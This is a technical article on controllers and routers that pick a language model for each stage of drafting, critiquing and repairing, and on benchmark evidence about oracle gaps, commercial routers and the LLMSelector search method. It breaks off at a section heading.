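# Controllers that choose a language model for each step of drafting and revising, and what happens when they choose wrongly

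## Drafting, revising and the controller that assigns models

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write replies to prompts. Many systems built on such models answer a request in several calls, such as one to write a draft, one to look for faults in it and one to rewrite it. Each call with a fixed job is a stage, and the sequence of stages is a pipeline. A developer can use different models for different stages by keeping a pool of models and adding a controller, which chooses one for each stage and may also decide when the work is finished.

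*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic pipeline, in which a drafter (the paper's "generator") writes an initial answer, a critic comments on it, and a reviser uses the comments to improve it. The paper also gives the simplest reason for mixing models. If model A gives better feedback than model B but writes and revises worse, then using A as the critic and B for the other two jobs works better than using either model alone. A pipeline that can stop early also needs an acceptance test to decide whether an output is good enough to keep. The test can be a program run, a numerical score or another model's verdict.

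### One request from question to answer

*VINELM* (Pagonas, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "What were Europe's sales last quarter?" as its running example. The figures are in a database that accepts only queries written in SQL, a formal language. One model turns the question into a query, and the database runs it. If the run fails, a model in the repair stage receives the error and writes a corrected query, and the loop continues up to a fixed number of rounds. The repair stage serves as both critic and reviser.

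The database supplies much of the criticism by reporting what went wrong. *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes an open-source pipeline of this kind and gives a typical example. The draft query mentions a column named "order_date". The database rejects the query with an error code for an undefined column and a hint that the writer perhaps meant "orders.order_timestamp". The pipeline gives the model the code, the message and the hint, along with the question and a description of the tables, and the model tries again.

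Ijaz's pipeline accepts the first query that runs without an error and returns at least one row, regardless of the model's own assessment of whether the query is right. In its fullest setting, it allows five repair rounds, then returns the best result found.

This test takes little compute, but it can accept wrong queries and reject correct ones. *Post-SQLFix* (2026) notes that a faulty query may run and silently return incorrect results. For example, a query that adds up the wrong quarter passes because it returns a row and no error. A correct query can also return nothing. Ijaz gives the example of a question about whether there are any orders from Antarctica, where an empty result may be the right answer. The test rejects the query, and the repair that follows sometimes makes it wrong.

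Pagonas and colleagues show a database request for which switching models between drafting and repair works better than using any one of three models throughout. GLM 4.7 alone reaches the correct answer but exceeds the fixed spending limit. Gemma 27B and Qwen 32B, each used alone, stay within the limit but return wrong answers. A run that uses GLM 4.7 to write the query, Gemma 27B for the first repair and Qwen 32B for the second reaches the correct answer within the limit. Pagonas and colleagues picked this request as an illustration, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

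### Model variants

A model variant is any model a controller can choose. Variants may be different models, different sizes or effort settings, or different training stages of one model. An effort setting controls how much a model reasons and checks before it answers.

Variants differ in price. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and they charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. The table below lists four variants that the AI company Anthropic sold in November 2026. The two lowest prices come from Anthropic's documentation pages *Claude Haiku 5.5* and *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, and the highest comes from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The suggested uses, and the fact that Opus costs half as much as Fable, come from *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer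 blog.

| Variant | Dollars per million tokens, read / written | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | from 0.10 / 0.50 | Classification, routing, extraction, side tasks for a larger model |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2 / 10 | Well-scoped everyday work, such as a bug fix |
| Opus 5.5 | 4 / 20 | Most coding and office work |
| Fable 5.2 | 8 / 40 | The hardest technical projects, long unattended runs |

The most expensive of these models costs up to 80 times as much per token as the cheapest. The effort setting can affect cost nearly as much, because it changes how many tokens a model writes. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked Haiku for the same drawing, a pelican on a bicycle, at several settings. The lowest took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents, while the highest took 5 minutes 9 seconds and cost 3.4 cents, about 36 times as much. This is only one drawing, but Osmani warns more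 generally that beyond the "high" setting, one more level of effort can cost as much as a bigger model. With more effort, a model thinks longer and checks more, but it does not gain knowledge or skill it lacks, and for those a developer has to change models. Anthropic also offers a mode that, by Franzen's account, writes up to 2.5 times as fast for double the token price.

Variants also make somewhat different mistakes. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same 255 text puzzles. Logical deduction was the easiest or second-easiest category for the five Claude models and Moonshot's Kimi K3, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes. These comparisons are rough, because some categories had as few as 13 puzzles. On the 193 puzzles that all nine models completed, the failures overlapped heavily. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% of these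 puzzles overall, but 73% of those that GPT-6.1 Sol failed. Even so, 91.2% of these puzzles were solved by at least one model, compared with 76.7% by GPT-6.1 Sol alone.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. A pool of four strong models from one company may therefore be less varied than you would expect from its size.

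### Routers, cascades and controllers

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two ways of choosing a model while a system is in use. A router examines the query and sends all of it to one model, once. A cascade tries a cheap model first and calls a stronger one if the output fails a test, which is called an escalation. For the sales question, a router would read the question and pick a model before any SQL was written. A cascade would have a small model write a query, then call a larger model if the result was poor.

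After an escalation, the stronger model starts afresh in some cascades and refines the weaker model's output in others. Cascades of the second kind already consist of a drafter and a reviser with a test between them. Machine translation has long worked this way, using a quality score to choose which sentences go to a second system for correction.

A controller makes more decisions than a router. It chooses the variant for the next stage, assigns each variant a role, and decides whether a draft needs revising and when to stop. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) describes a controller that picks one of five actions at each step: respond, retrieve information, call a tool, verify, or stop. It keeps choosing until it picks "stop" or reaches a limit. The language model does the reasoning within each action. Because the controller compares "verify" and "stop"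 with the other actions on one scale, another check has to be worth the resources it uses, as any other action does.

The same two models can produce different results at different costs depending on which role each is given, a choice that is easy to overlook. In a common arrangement, a large model divides up a task and assigns the parts to smaller ones. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* reverses this. A cheaper model, Sonnet or Haiku, carries out the whole task and consults Opus when it meets a decision it cannot reasonably solve. Opus returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and writes nothing that the user sees. A weak point of this arrangement is that the cheaper model must recognise when it is stuck. Moslem and Kelleher cite experiments in which models' reported confidence matched their correctness poorly.

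### History

FrugalGPT (2023) used a cascade, which tries language models in a fixed order learned from past queries until a small scoring model rates an answer above a threshold. In the same year, Self-Refine popularised the loop of drafting, feedback and revision. Chen and colleagues note that most later work on such systems, which call a model several times, used the same model at every stage. RouteLLM (2024) trained routers to choose between a strong model and a weak one, using people's preferences between pairs of answers. Moslem and Kelleher report that its best version recovered half the quality gap between GPT-4 and the weaker Mixtral by sending 13.4% of queries to GPT-4, while random selection needed to send 49%. According to *MemPilot* (2026), later work used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to select models over several steps rather than once per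 query.

### Design choices

Moslem and Kelleher divide current methods into six families. Five are guided by the estimated difficulty of the query, human preferences, groups of similar queries, reinforcement learning, or a model's uncertainty about its own output, and the sixth is cascades. Practical systems usually combine several families, so their survey also classifies methods by when they choose, what information they use, and how they compute the choice. For a pipeline with several stages, it also helps to ask how much of the work each choice covers.

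If the controller chooses a model before the run, it needs no trial calls but can use only the question and past averages. During the run, it can also use the draft, the error message and the time already spent to revise its plan.

A controller can choose a model once per query, once per stage, or for even smaller pieces of work. R2-Reasoner, one of the systems in the survey, splits a problem into reasoning steps and assigns each step to a model. R2R chooses a model for each token. A small model writes most of the answer, and a large one takes over at the few tokens where the two would reason differently. Finer choices allow better combinations of models but are harder to search. Pagonas and colleagues count the possibilities for the database pipeline with eight models and at most two repairs. A run may end after the draft, after one repair or after two, which gives 8 + 8² + 8³ = 584 sequences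 of models. If one model must handle both repairs, only 64 pairings of drafter and repairer remain.

The controller can follow a rule or learn from data. A rule can be as simple as "escalate if the score is below 0.7", and it needs no training. A classifier learns from records of which model succeeded on which query. A bandit algorithm keeps learning while in use by trying different models, observing the feedback and shifting towards those that do well. Reinforcement learning can train a controller to make a series of choices. Many systems combine these methods, for example by using a classifier for the first choice and a threshold for escalation.

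The controller can use the wording of the query, facts about the models (price, speed, speciality), signals from the output, and feedback gathered over time. In the experiments that Moslem and Kelleher cite, classifiers trained to predict whether an answer was correct did better than asking the model how sure it was. However, a system called AutoMix got a useful signal for escalation by showing the model a few examples of how to check an answer.

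None of the methods the survey covers combines signals from the output with learning during use, and most work concerns a single choice of model. Both gaps matter for pipelines that revise. The survey also deals with independently trained models and mentions different effort levels of one model only in passing, although a controller can choose among those too.

### Kinds of routing error

A routing error is choosing a variant or stopping point that gives a worse expected result than another available choice at the same cost. A single outcome does not settle whether the controller erred, because a sensible choice can still lead to a wrong answer and a careless one to a right answer. Overspending counts as an error because money is limited, and money spent on a needlessly strong drafter could have paid for a better repair.

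| Error | In the sales example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak a variant | A small model writes a query across many linked tables and joins them wrongly | Wrong answer or extra repairs |
| Too strong a variant | The dearest model writes a one-table lookup that the cheapest would get right | Same answer at a higher price |
| Wrong specialist | A model that is good with prose reviews the SQL, though an equally priced one knows SQL better | Faults go unnoticed |
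| Needless revision | A correct query returns no rows and goes to repair | Added cost, and perhaps a spoiled draft |
| Stopping too early | A query for the wrong quarter runs cleanly and passes the test | Wrong answer reaches the manager |
| Stopping too late | Repairs continue on a question that the database cannot answer | Cost and delay for nothing |

Moslem and Kelleher stress that choosing too weak a model risks an incorrect response, while choosing too strong a model wastes only money and time. Yet most of the methods they survey add the error rate and the price into a single score, which does not distinguish an expensive but safe mistake from a cheap but harmful one. They cite a benchmark in which routers chose models by the query's category. The routers sent some jailbreaking attempts, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, to weaker and less safe models, and sent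 simple queries to the strongest model.

Moslem and Kelleher describe "routing collapse", in which a router picks the most expensive model too often as a growing budget makes more expensive models available, even when a cheaper one would do. It affects routers that predict a score for each model and pick the highest. The predicted scores are often close together, so a small prediction error changes which model is picked.

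Some requests are beyond every model in the pool. For 17 of the 193 puzzles (8.8%) in the test by Sharma and colleagues, none of the nine models found the right answer. No choice of a single model would have solved those puzzles, and each escalation could only add cost.

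## Checking whether choosing between models can help

Before building a controller, a developer can measure whether choosing between the models in the pool could help. The developer makes a table with a row for each test question and a column for each model variant. Each entry records whether the variant answered correctly and what the answer cost.

Suppose a cheap model, A, answers 6 of 10 questions correctly at 1 cent each, and a stronger model, B, answers 8 correctly at 9 cents each. A correctly answers one of the two questions B gets wrong. B is the best single model. The random-mix baseline sends each question to A or B at random with fixed probabilities, so its expected accuracy and cost are weighted averages of theirs. The oracle is an imaginary selector that is given each model's results in advance and picks the cheapest model that answers correctly. If neither does, it picks A to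 save money.

| Way of choosing | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 1 cent |
| Always B | 80% | 9 cents |
| Coin that sends 30% of questions to B | 66% | 3.4 cents |
| Oracle | 90% | 3.4 cents |

A router that spent 3.4 cents per question and got 65% right would be more accurate than A and cheaper than B, but it would do worse than the coin. For this reason, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) use the random mix as their main yardstick in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. They note that RouterBench, a 2024 test set for routers, included the same baseline, and that none of its trained routers beat that baseline.

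The oracle gap is the difference between the oracle's score and the best single model's score, which is 10 points in this example. It is meant to show the most that choosing between models could add, but the usual calculation overestimates it.

### Why the oracle looks too good

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. If the table holds only one run per model, lucky runs raise the oracle's score as if they reflected skill.

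If two identical models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and their results are independent, both fail 25% of the time, so the one-run oracle scores 75%. A selector that must choose a model before seeing an answer will score 50% however it chooses, so the 25-point gap is due entirely to chance.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the general formulas. Let pₘ be the chance that model m answers a given question correctly:

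- The best expected score from committing to one model is the largest pₘ.
- The chance that at least one model succeeds, if their luck is independent, is 1 − ∏(1 − pₘ), where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the models.

The oracle's accuracy exceeds the best model's by the chance that the best model fails, multiplied by the chance that at least one other succeeds. For the two identical models, that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This inflation grows quickly with the size of the pool. If ten models are each right 10% of the time, the oracle's accuracy is 65.1%, but choosing any one of them still gives 10%.

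Independence is an assumption. If the two 50% models always succeeded or failed together, the oracle would score 50%, and if exactly one of them succeeded each time, it would score 100%. The one-run oracle's score therefore depends on more than the models' success rates, and a reported gap means little unless we know how the answers were sampled.

Chen measured the inflation with 11 open models and 30 answers per model to each question. It was 0.4 percentage points on GSM8K (school maths problems), 3.5 on MATH-500 (competition maths) and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The inflation came from 13 of the 500 GSM8K questions and 73 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, and averaged about 14 points on each of those questions. On most of the others, at least one model was right all 30 times. The models ran at a low-randomness setting, so more random settings could produce more inflation.

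Averaging several runs helps, but the model that looks best on a question may still have been lucky. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimate the resulting bias. For L equally good models with G runs each, it is roughly σ√(2 ln L / G), where σ is the spread of scores between single runs. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the bias. They ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The uncorrected oracle overstated accuracy by 1.2% on average and by up to 8.7%, and it also made routing look cheaper than it would be.

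A substantial gap remained after the correction. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%, and the corrected oracle averaged 88.8%. Averaged over the benchmarks, the corrected oracle made 54% fewer errors, and it could match the best model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. These figures are for a perfect selector, which nobody has built, and most of the study's team work at Martian, a routing company that benefits if the gap is large. Still, the results make it unlikely that the gap is due only to luck.

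### How much of the gap is task type

A selector may be able to close much of the gap without understanding individual questions. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 models the same 294 questions across seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran everything twice with identical settings and sampling randomness turned off, yet 5.37% of the 4,116 model-question pairs changed between right and wrong. The counts below credit a model only when it was right both times.

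| Way of choosing | Correct out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 5) | 245 |
| Best model for each language | 248 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
| Oracle | 274 |

A fixed list with one model per task type recovers 21 of the 29 questions in the gap, and choosing by language as well recovers 2 more. The remaining 6 are 2% of the questions, too few for this test to distinguish from variation between identical runs. Lee had planned to consider a trained router if the gap exceeded 5 percentage points. The gap was 9.9 points, but Lee decided against building a router after seeing how few questions the list left unrecovered.

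The list Lee adopted uses price to settle some near-ties. The models it assigns answer 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while Opus answers 245 for $7.69. But 88% of the list's cost comes from using an expensive model, Claude Fable 5, for 14 Korean coding questions. Sending all coding questions to the cheaper Grok 4.3 gives 259 correct answers for $0.51.

These scores are probably too high, because Lee used the same questions to choose the models and test the lists. Each task type also came from a single source, so the list's score may partly reflect quirks of those sources. The baseline is uncertain too, because the next two models scored 244 and 243, and five different models came first across ten reasonable scoring methods.

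Each stage of a pipeline has a fixed job, so a developer already knows part of the task type. Assigning a fixed model to each stage might therefore, even without a controller, provide some of the gain available from choosing between models.

### The routing plateau

Trained routers try to predict which model will succeed on each question. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks under the same conditions. The top five methods on each benchmark differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and the differences they could test were not statistically significant. The best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, not much better than always using the best single model, which scored 11.4 to 37.2 points below it. The top methods were also nearly tied when the score included cost.

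One of the simplest methods, k-nearest neighbours, did as well as almost any other method. It finds the past questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them.

Lu and colleagues argue that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall and struggle to predict which will succeed on a particular question. Several findings support this explanation:

- On hard questions, which only a few models answered correctly, routers chose almost the same models as usual. The correct answers were spread much more evenly across the pool.
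- Hard questions made up 8.5% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.
- Two routers could pick different models on as many as 70% of questions and still get almost the same score, because each won about as many of those disagreements as it lost.

More training helped only a little. Lu and colleagues expanded one training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger model to represent the questions, and trained that model together with the router. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.24 points across eight routers but stayed about 13 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router matched that average with the same extra data and larger model but no joint training.

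To check whether luck explained the gap, the team collected ten answers from each model on one benchmark and took the majority result. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. But a majority vote treats a model that is right six times in ten as always right, so this score can still be higher than a single choice would achieve.

The study's result also differs from Lee's. Within broad subjects such as maths or reading comprehension, the best router was still 6.5 to 15.6 points below the oracle, whereas Lee found that little of the gap remained after sorting by task type and language. Lee's pool contained newer models, the question set was small, and Lee fitted the list to the test questions. Any of these could explain the difference, so a developer cannot assume that a list of task types will close most of the gap on other work.

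### Commercial routers against a weighted coin

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings to find out whether companies that sell routing have better methods than academic teams. They used 800 questions, split equally among eight categories that included coding, maths, office work and tool use. They recorded which model each router picked and then ran that model themselves, so that the same prices and marking applied to every router.

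The baseline randomly chose between Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap model, and Claude Opus 5, a strong one, at the same average cost as the router. A second baseline used two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, because some routers did not yet offer Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table shows each router's accuracy minus the baseline's, in percentage points.

| Router | Settings | Against Flash and Opus | Against Luna and Sol |
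|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 6 | −2.0 to −8.8 | −1.0 to −6.1 |
| Azure Model Router | 2 | −2.2, −8.4 | −1.3, −5.1 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | −4.1, −8.8 | −1.6, −6.0 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Nadir | 2 | −1.4, −1.8 | +0.4, −0.1 |
| OrcaRouter | 1 | −10.5 | −8.0 |

No router setting beat the mix of Flash and Opus, and only vLLM's came within the margin of error. When Wang and colleagues compared each router with a pair of models available to it, five settings were within the margin of error of a random choice between the two, and the other nine did worse. Nadir's two-model setting got 81.1% of questions right for about $120 per thousand, while the mix of Flash and Opus got 81.2% right for $10.

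Some of these comparisons are imperfect. OpenRouter picks the models its users choose most often for similar tasks, rather than predicting quality. The vLLM router had been trained on the team's own training questions and is not designed to save money. Nadir's users choose the models, but at the time only four Claude models were available. The questions were in English and came from benchmarks, so they may not resemble ordinary requests. Each model answered each question only once.

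Wang and colleagues identify four patterns behind the poor results.

Routers showed little tendency to send harder questions to stronger models. No router's correlation between question difficulty and model strength exceeded +0.20, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no relationship.

Questions that need long answers tend to be harder, but in five settings the router tended to send them to cheaper models. An expensive model costs the most when its answers are long, so a router can improve its score per dollar by saving that model for short answers.

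Many routers relied on semantic matching, meaning they recognised the kind of question and sent nearly all questions of that kind to one model. If the maths questions in its training data are hard, such a router may send even trivial sums to the strongest model.

Most routers had a poorly chosen pool, spreading questions over models that were worse value than others available. OrcaRouter used 96 different models on the test, while Nadir chose from a short list that left out the best-value models.

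### When escalation pays

The usual way of scoring routers encourages difficulty blindness. Sending the hardest questions to the stronger model may add few correct answers, because both models fail on many of them.

Wang and colleagues show this with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty d, and sets the chance of a correct answer at σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The gain in accuracy from escalating to a model of ability θ₁ from one of ability θ₂ is then

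σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d).

With abilities of 2 and 0, the formula gives these results:

| Difficulty | Weaker model correct | Stronger model correct | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 99% | 0.04 |
| −1 | 73% | 95% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 5% | 27% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 0.04 |

The gain from escalation is largest at difficulty 1, halfway between the two models' abilities. Escalation adds as little at difficulty 5 as at difficulty −3, where the weaker model usually answers correctly on its own. The team's test data followed the same pattern. With a budget to escalate a fifth of the questions, escalating those between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave accuracy 6.3 points higher than escalating the hardest fifth.

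Whether difficulty blindness is a fault therefore depends on what the developer wants. Wang and colleagues think users would want the stronger model to attempt a very hard question even if it is likely to fail, but they present this as a judgement that others may reject. A pass-or-fail score gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, which could matter in a pipeline, where a later stage might be able to repair such a draft.

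The team propose scoring routers differently. They would check separately whether a router sends hard questions to the strong model, use each model's average price regardless of answer length, and test whether the router can tell hard questions from easy ones within a single source.

The study's own router predicts a question's difficulty from the internal activity of a mid-sized language model as it reads the question, then sends questions above a difficulty threshold to Opus and the rest to Flash. On question categories absent from its training data, it avoided all four patterns but still scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below the coin, a difference at or within the margin of error. Knowing each question's difficulty perfectly would have changed little, because Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus overall and cost 96% less.

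Routing had more potential to help when the cheap model was much weaker, but sorting questions by difficulty lowered the usual score. In tests pairing Opus with a small open model, a selector given each question's exact difficulty scored 1.9 to 6.4 points below random choice. The hardest questions also tended to need the longest answers, so the selector spent its budget on expensive attempts that often failed.

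### Choosing a small pool

The oracle's score is a poor guide to how many models a pool needs, because adding a model can never lower it. Even a model that guesses at random will sometimes raise it. A better test is whether the extra model improves the score of a selector that could be built in practice.

A pool of two models is often large enough. Wang and colleagues calculated the best result for pools of different sizes, assuming that the selector knew every question's difficulty and sent harder questions to stronger models. Two models always came within 1 point of the best pool of any size. A larger pool also needs more thresholds, any of which can be set wrongly.

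A larger pool might still help if its models had different specialities. The team tested this by extending the Rasch model with up to eight kinds of specialist skill, but its predictions improved only slightly. They accept that specialities can matter more when a router chooses among several leading models. They also found that routing by source beat routing by difficulty in an older, more varied pool. Lee's pool contained several leading models with nearly equal overall scores, which may be why task type mattered so much there.

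A developer can reasonably start with a cheap model that performs well for its price and the strongest model they can afford. They can leave out any model that costs more than randomly splitting questions between two others to get the same accuracy. A third model is worth adding only if it improves results on questions that weren't used to choose it, and by more than results vary between identical runs. If the cheap model is nearly as good as the strong one, as Flash was, the developer may do best to use it for everything and not build a router.

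### Pipelines that see intermediate outputs

These studies mostly concern selectors that choose one model for the whole job, usually from the question alone. Wang and colleagues left out routers that choose again at each turn of a coding session. Lu and colleagues suggest that a partly written answer might show difficulties that are not apparent from the question. Fowler and colleagues kept the same model throughout each multi-step task. They expect that switching between steps could gain more, but they did not measure it. The plateau may therefore not apply to a controller that can read a draft or an error message.

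Chen's limit on a single choice does not apply to such a controller either. Suppose one of the two 50% models writes a draft, a perfect acceptance test checks it, and the other model tries again if it fails. The pipeline then scores 75%. But calling the same model twice would also score 75% if the two attempts were independent, so the gain comes from the test and the second attempt. To measure what choosing between models adds, a developer has to compare the pipeline with one that spends the same amount but uses a single model throughout.

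Fowler and colleagues estimate how much a test of the answers could add if, unlike real tests, it made no mistakes and cost nothing. Picking the best answer after all 21 models had tried once reduced errors by 66%, compared with 54% for the corrected oracle that chose a model in advance. With ten attempts from every model, the reduction was 82%, but the average cost per question was $9.34, compared with $0.17 for the best single model.

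The case for a pool of only two models is also weaker in a pipeline. Wang and colleagues tested only which model should answer the question, so their test would miss a model that drafts poorly but critiques well.

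## Assigning a model to each stage before the run

The simplest controller is a fixed table that lists one model for each stage, such as Opus for drafting and revising and Haiku for criticising. A developer fills in the table once, using test questions with known answers, and the pipeline uses the same models for every request.

With K models and L stages there are Kᴸ possible tables. Ten models and three stages give 1,000 tables, and testing each on 200 questions would take 200,000 runs of the pipeline. The four-stage SQL pipeline in *SCOPE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 279,841 possible tables with a pool of 23 models. Testing every table is expensive even for a small pipeline. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about $124 to test all 81 tables for nine models and two stages on 200 maths problems.

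### How LLMSelector fills in the table

Chen and colleagues designed LLMSelector, published in February 2025, to avoid most of this testing by choosing the model for one stage at a time. It needs training questions with known answers and works as follows:

1. Start with a random table and give each training question its own copy.
2. Nominate a stage, taking the stages in turn.
3. For each question, try every model in that stage while leaving the other stages unchanged. A diagnosing model scores how well the nominated stage did its job.
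4. Enter the best-scoring model in that question's table.
5. Take the most common table across all the questions as the current result.
6. Repeat from step 2 until a full round of stages changes nothing or the budget runs out.

One round with ten models and three stages takes 30 trials per question instead of 1,000.

The diagnosing model reads the question, the output of every stage, the final answer and the correct answer. If the final answer is wrong, it decides whether the nominated stage caused the mistake. The score for stage i is then

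pᵢ = p̂ᵢ + γp,

where p̂ᵢ is the diagnosing model's verdict on the stage, p is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ sets how much the final answer counts. Because the diagnosing model needs the correct answer, it can help to fill in the table but cannot check drafts once the pipeline is in use.

### An example with two stages

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with an artificial task. Each question contains a long table of numbered sums and asks for the answer to one of them. A "locate" stage copies the requested sum from the table, and a "solve" stage calculates the answer. Every sum has the form X + (10.9 > 10.11), where a true comparison counts as 1, so 48 + (10.9 > 10.11) is 49.

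Claude 3.5 Sonnet always located the right sum but treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved every sum correctly but often copied out the wrong one. When each model did both jobs, Claude scored 0% and Gemini scored 30%. The pipeline scored 100% when Claude located the sum and Gemini solved it.

This example had five models to choose from for each of two stages, which gives 25 possible assignments. A search guided only by final answers gets stuck if it starts with GPT-4o mini in both stages, because changing the model in only one stage does not improve those answers.

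LLMSelector does not get stuck here because it scores each stage separately. With Claude in the locate stage, the final answer is still wrong, but the diagnosing model detects that Claude copied out the right sum, so LLMSelector enters Claude in the table for that stage. It then tries all five models in the solve stage, and Gemini produces the correct answer. The search takes ten trials, while random search needed all 25 to guarantee finding the best table.

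### Assumptions and guarantee

A theorem gives conditions under which LLMSelector finds the best table. Let f be a table, and let f with i→k be the same table with model k in stage i. Let pᵢ(f, z) be how well stage i performs on question z. The theorem assumes that the final result depends only on these stage scores and never gets worse when one of them rises. It also makes two assumptions about the scores.

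**Stable ranking** (the paper's "intra-monotone"). If model k does a stage at least as well as model k′ alongside one set of models, it also does so alongside any other set:

pᵢ(f with i→k, z) ≥ pᵢ(f with i→k′, z) ⟹ pᵢ(f′ with i→k, z) ≥ pᵢ(f′ with i→k′, z), for every table f′.

**No harm to other stages** ("inter-monotone"). If model k does a stage better than k′, switching to k never makes another stage do worse:

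pᵢ(f with i→k, z) > pᵢ(f with i→k′, z) ⟹ pⱼ(f′ with i→k, z) ≥ pⱼ(f′ with i→k′, z), for every stage j and table f′.

If each training question also has exactly one best table, the theorem guarantees that LLMSelector finds the most accurate table for the training questions after one round. Under these assumptions, each stage has a single best model for a given question, whatever the other stages use, so each question's copy gains one correct entry per step and is complete after L steps. The most common copy is then the table that answers the most questions.

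The requirement of one best table is very demanding because the theorem counts answers only as right or wrong. A question has a unique best table only if one table gives a correct answer and the other 999 don't. Most questions in the paper's own tests don't meet this condition. On LiveCodeBench, where the task was to predict a program's output, using GPT-4o at every stage scored 86% and using Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every stage scored 89%. Both must therefore have been right on the same questions at least 75% of the time, and those questions have no unique best table.

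The theorem also covers only the training questions and assumes accurate stage scores. In practice, a language model estimates those scores. Chen and colleagues accept that the two monotonicity assumptions sometimes fail and argue that the method can still work, but the case for using it depends on experiments rather than on the theorem.

### When the best model depends on its partner

A reviser that works well only with drafts in a certain style breaks the stable-ranking assumption. In an invented example, drafter A shows its working and drafter B writes short answers. Reviser X is good at correcting worked steps, and reviser Y is good at correcting short answers.

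| | Reviser X | Reviser Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter A | 80% | 60% |
| Drafter B | 55% | 85% |

A search that starts with A and X and uses only final accuracy to compare pairs never reaches B and Y, because changing either model alone lowers the score. A diagnosing model would help only if it rated B's drafts above A's while X was still revising them.

Similar reversals occur in real pipelines. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested pipelines in which a planner divides up a task and an executor carries it out with software tools. With GPT-5.4 as the planner, MiniMax-M2.7 completed 80.4% of tasks on one benchmark and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 35.4%. With GLM-5.1 as the planner, Claude did better, by 79.1% to 69.9%. These averages do not strictly disprove LLMSelector's assumptions, which apply to each question separately. But a developer who tested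 the executors with only one planner could easily have picked the worse executor for the other planner.

A model that is strong in general can also do badly at a particular stage. Hua and colleagues tested a pipeline in which a planner was meant to pass questions to a solver with search tools. As the planner, Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the pool, often answered from memory instead. The pipeline scored 31.7% with Opus in both stages, and 74.3% with Opus as the solver and a small, cheap model, Ministral 3 8B, as the planner. Testing the stages together reveals this problem, which a developer might be able to fix by forcing the planner to hand over each question.

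### How much a good table gains

Chen and colleagues tested LLMSelector with ten models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used half of each dataset to choose a model for each stage and the other half to test those choices. In the debate pipeline, three models propose answers and three more debate them.

| Task | Pipeline | Best single model | LLMSelector |
|---|---|---|---|
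| LiveCodeBench: predict a program's output | Draft, criticise, revise | 89% | 95% |
| CommonGenHard: use 20–30 concepts in a paragraph | Draft, criticise, revise | 75% | 84% |
| SimpleQA: short factual questions | Debate | 21% | 28% |
| FEVER: check a claim | Debate | 65% | 70% |
| TableArithmetic: the sums described above | Locate, solve | 30% | 100% |
| TableBias: a riddle hidden in a table | Locate, solve | 44% | 100% |

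The paper reports gains of 5–70%, which are percentage points. The gains of 56 and 70 points come from the two artificial table tasks. On the other four tasks, the scores differ by 5 to 9 points, although the paper lists the CommonGenHard gain as 11.

These accuracy figures don't account for cost. Jiang and colleagues compared pipelines at equal cost, using 2026 models. With GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7, the pipeline solved 76.2% of coding tasks. At the same cost, that was 44 points more than a random mix of the two models' single-model pipelines and 8 points more than the best single-model pipeline from the whole pool. On three other benchmarks, their best mixed pairs beat the best single-model pipeline at equal cost by 2.2 to 9.4 points. Choosing the best pair after seeing the results probably inflates these gains somewhat.

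Huang and colleagues tested LLMSelector with newer models on a different problem. The goal was to find the cheapest assignment of models to stages that kept at least 99% of the quality of using GPT-5.2 at every stage. LLMSelector rarely found anything better than using GPT-5.2 at every stage, but the test did not suit it well because it optimizes for accuracy without accounting for price.

### Searching whole tables

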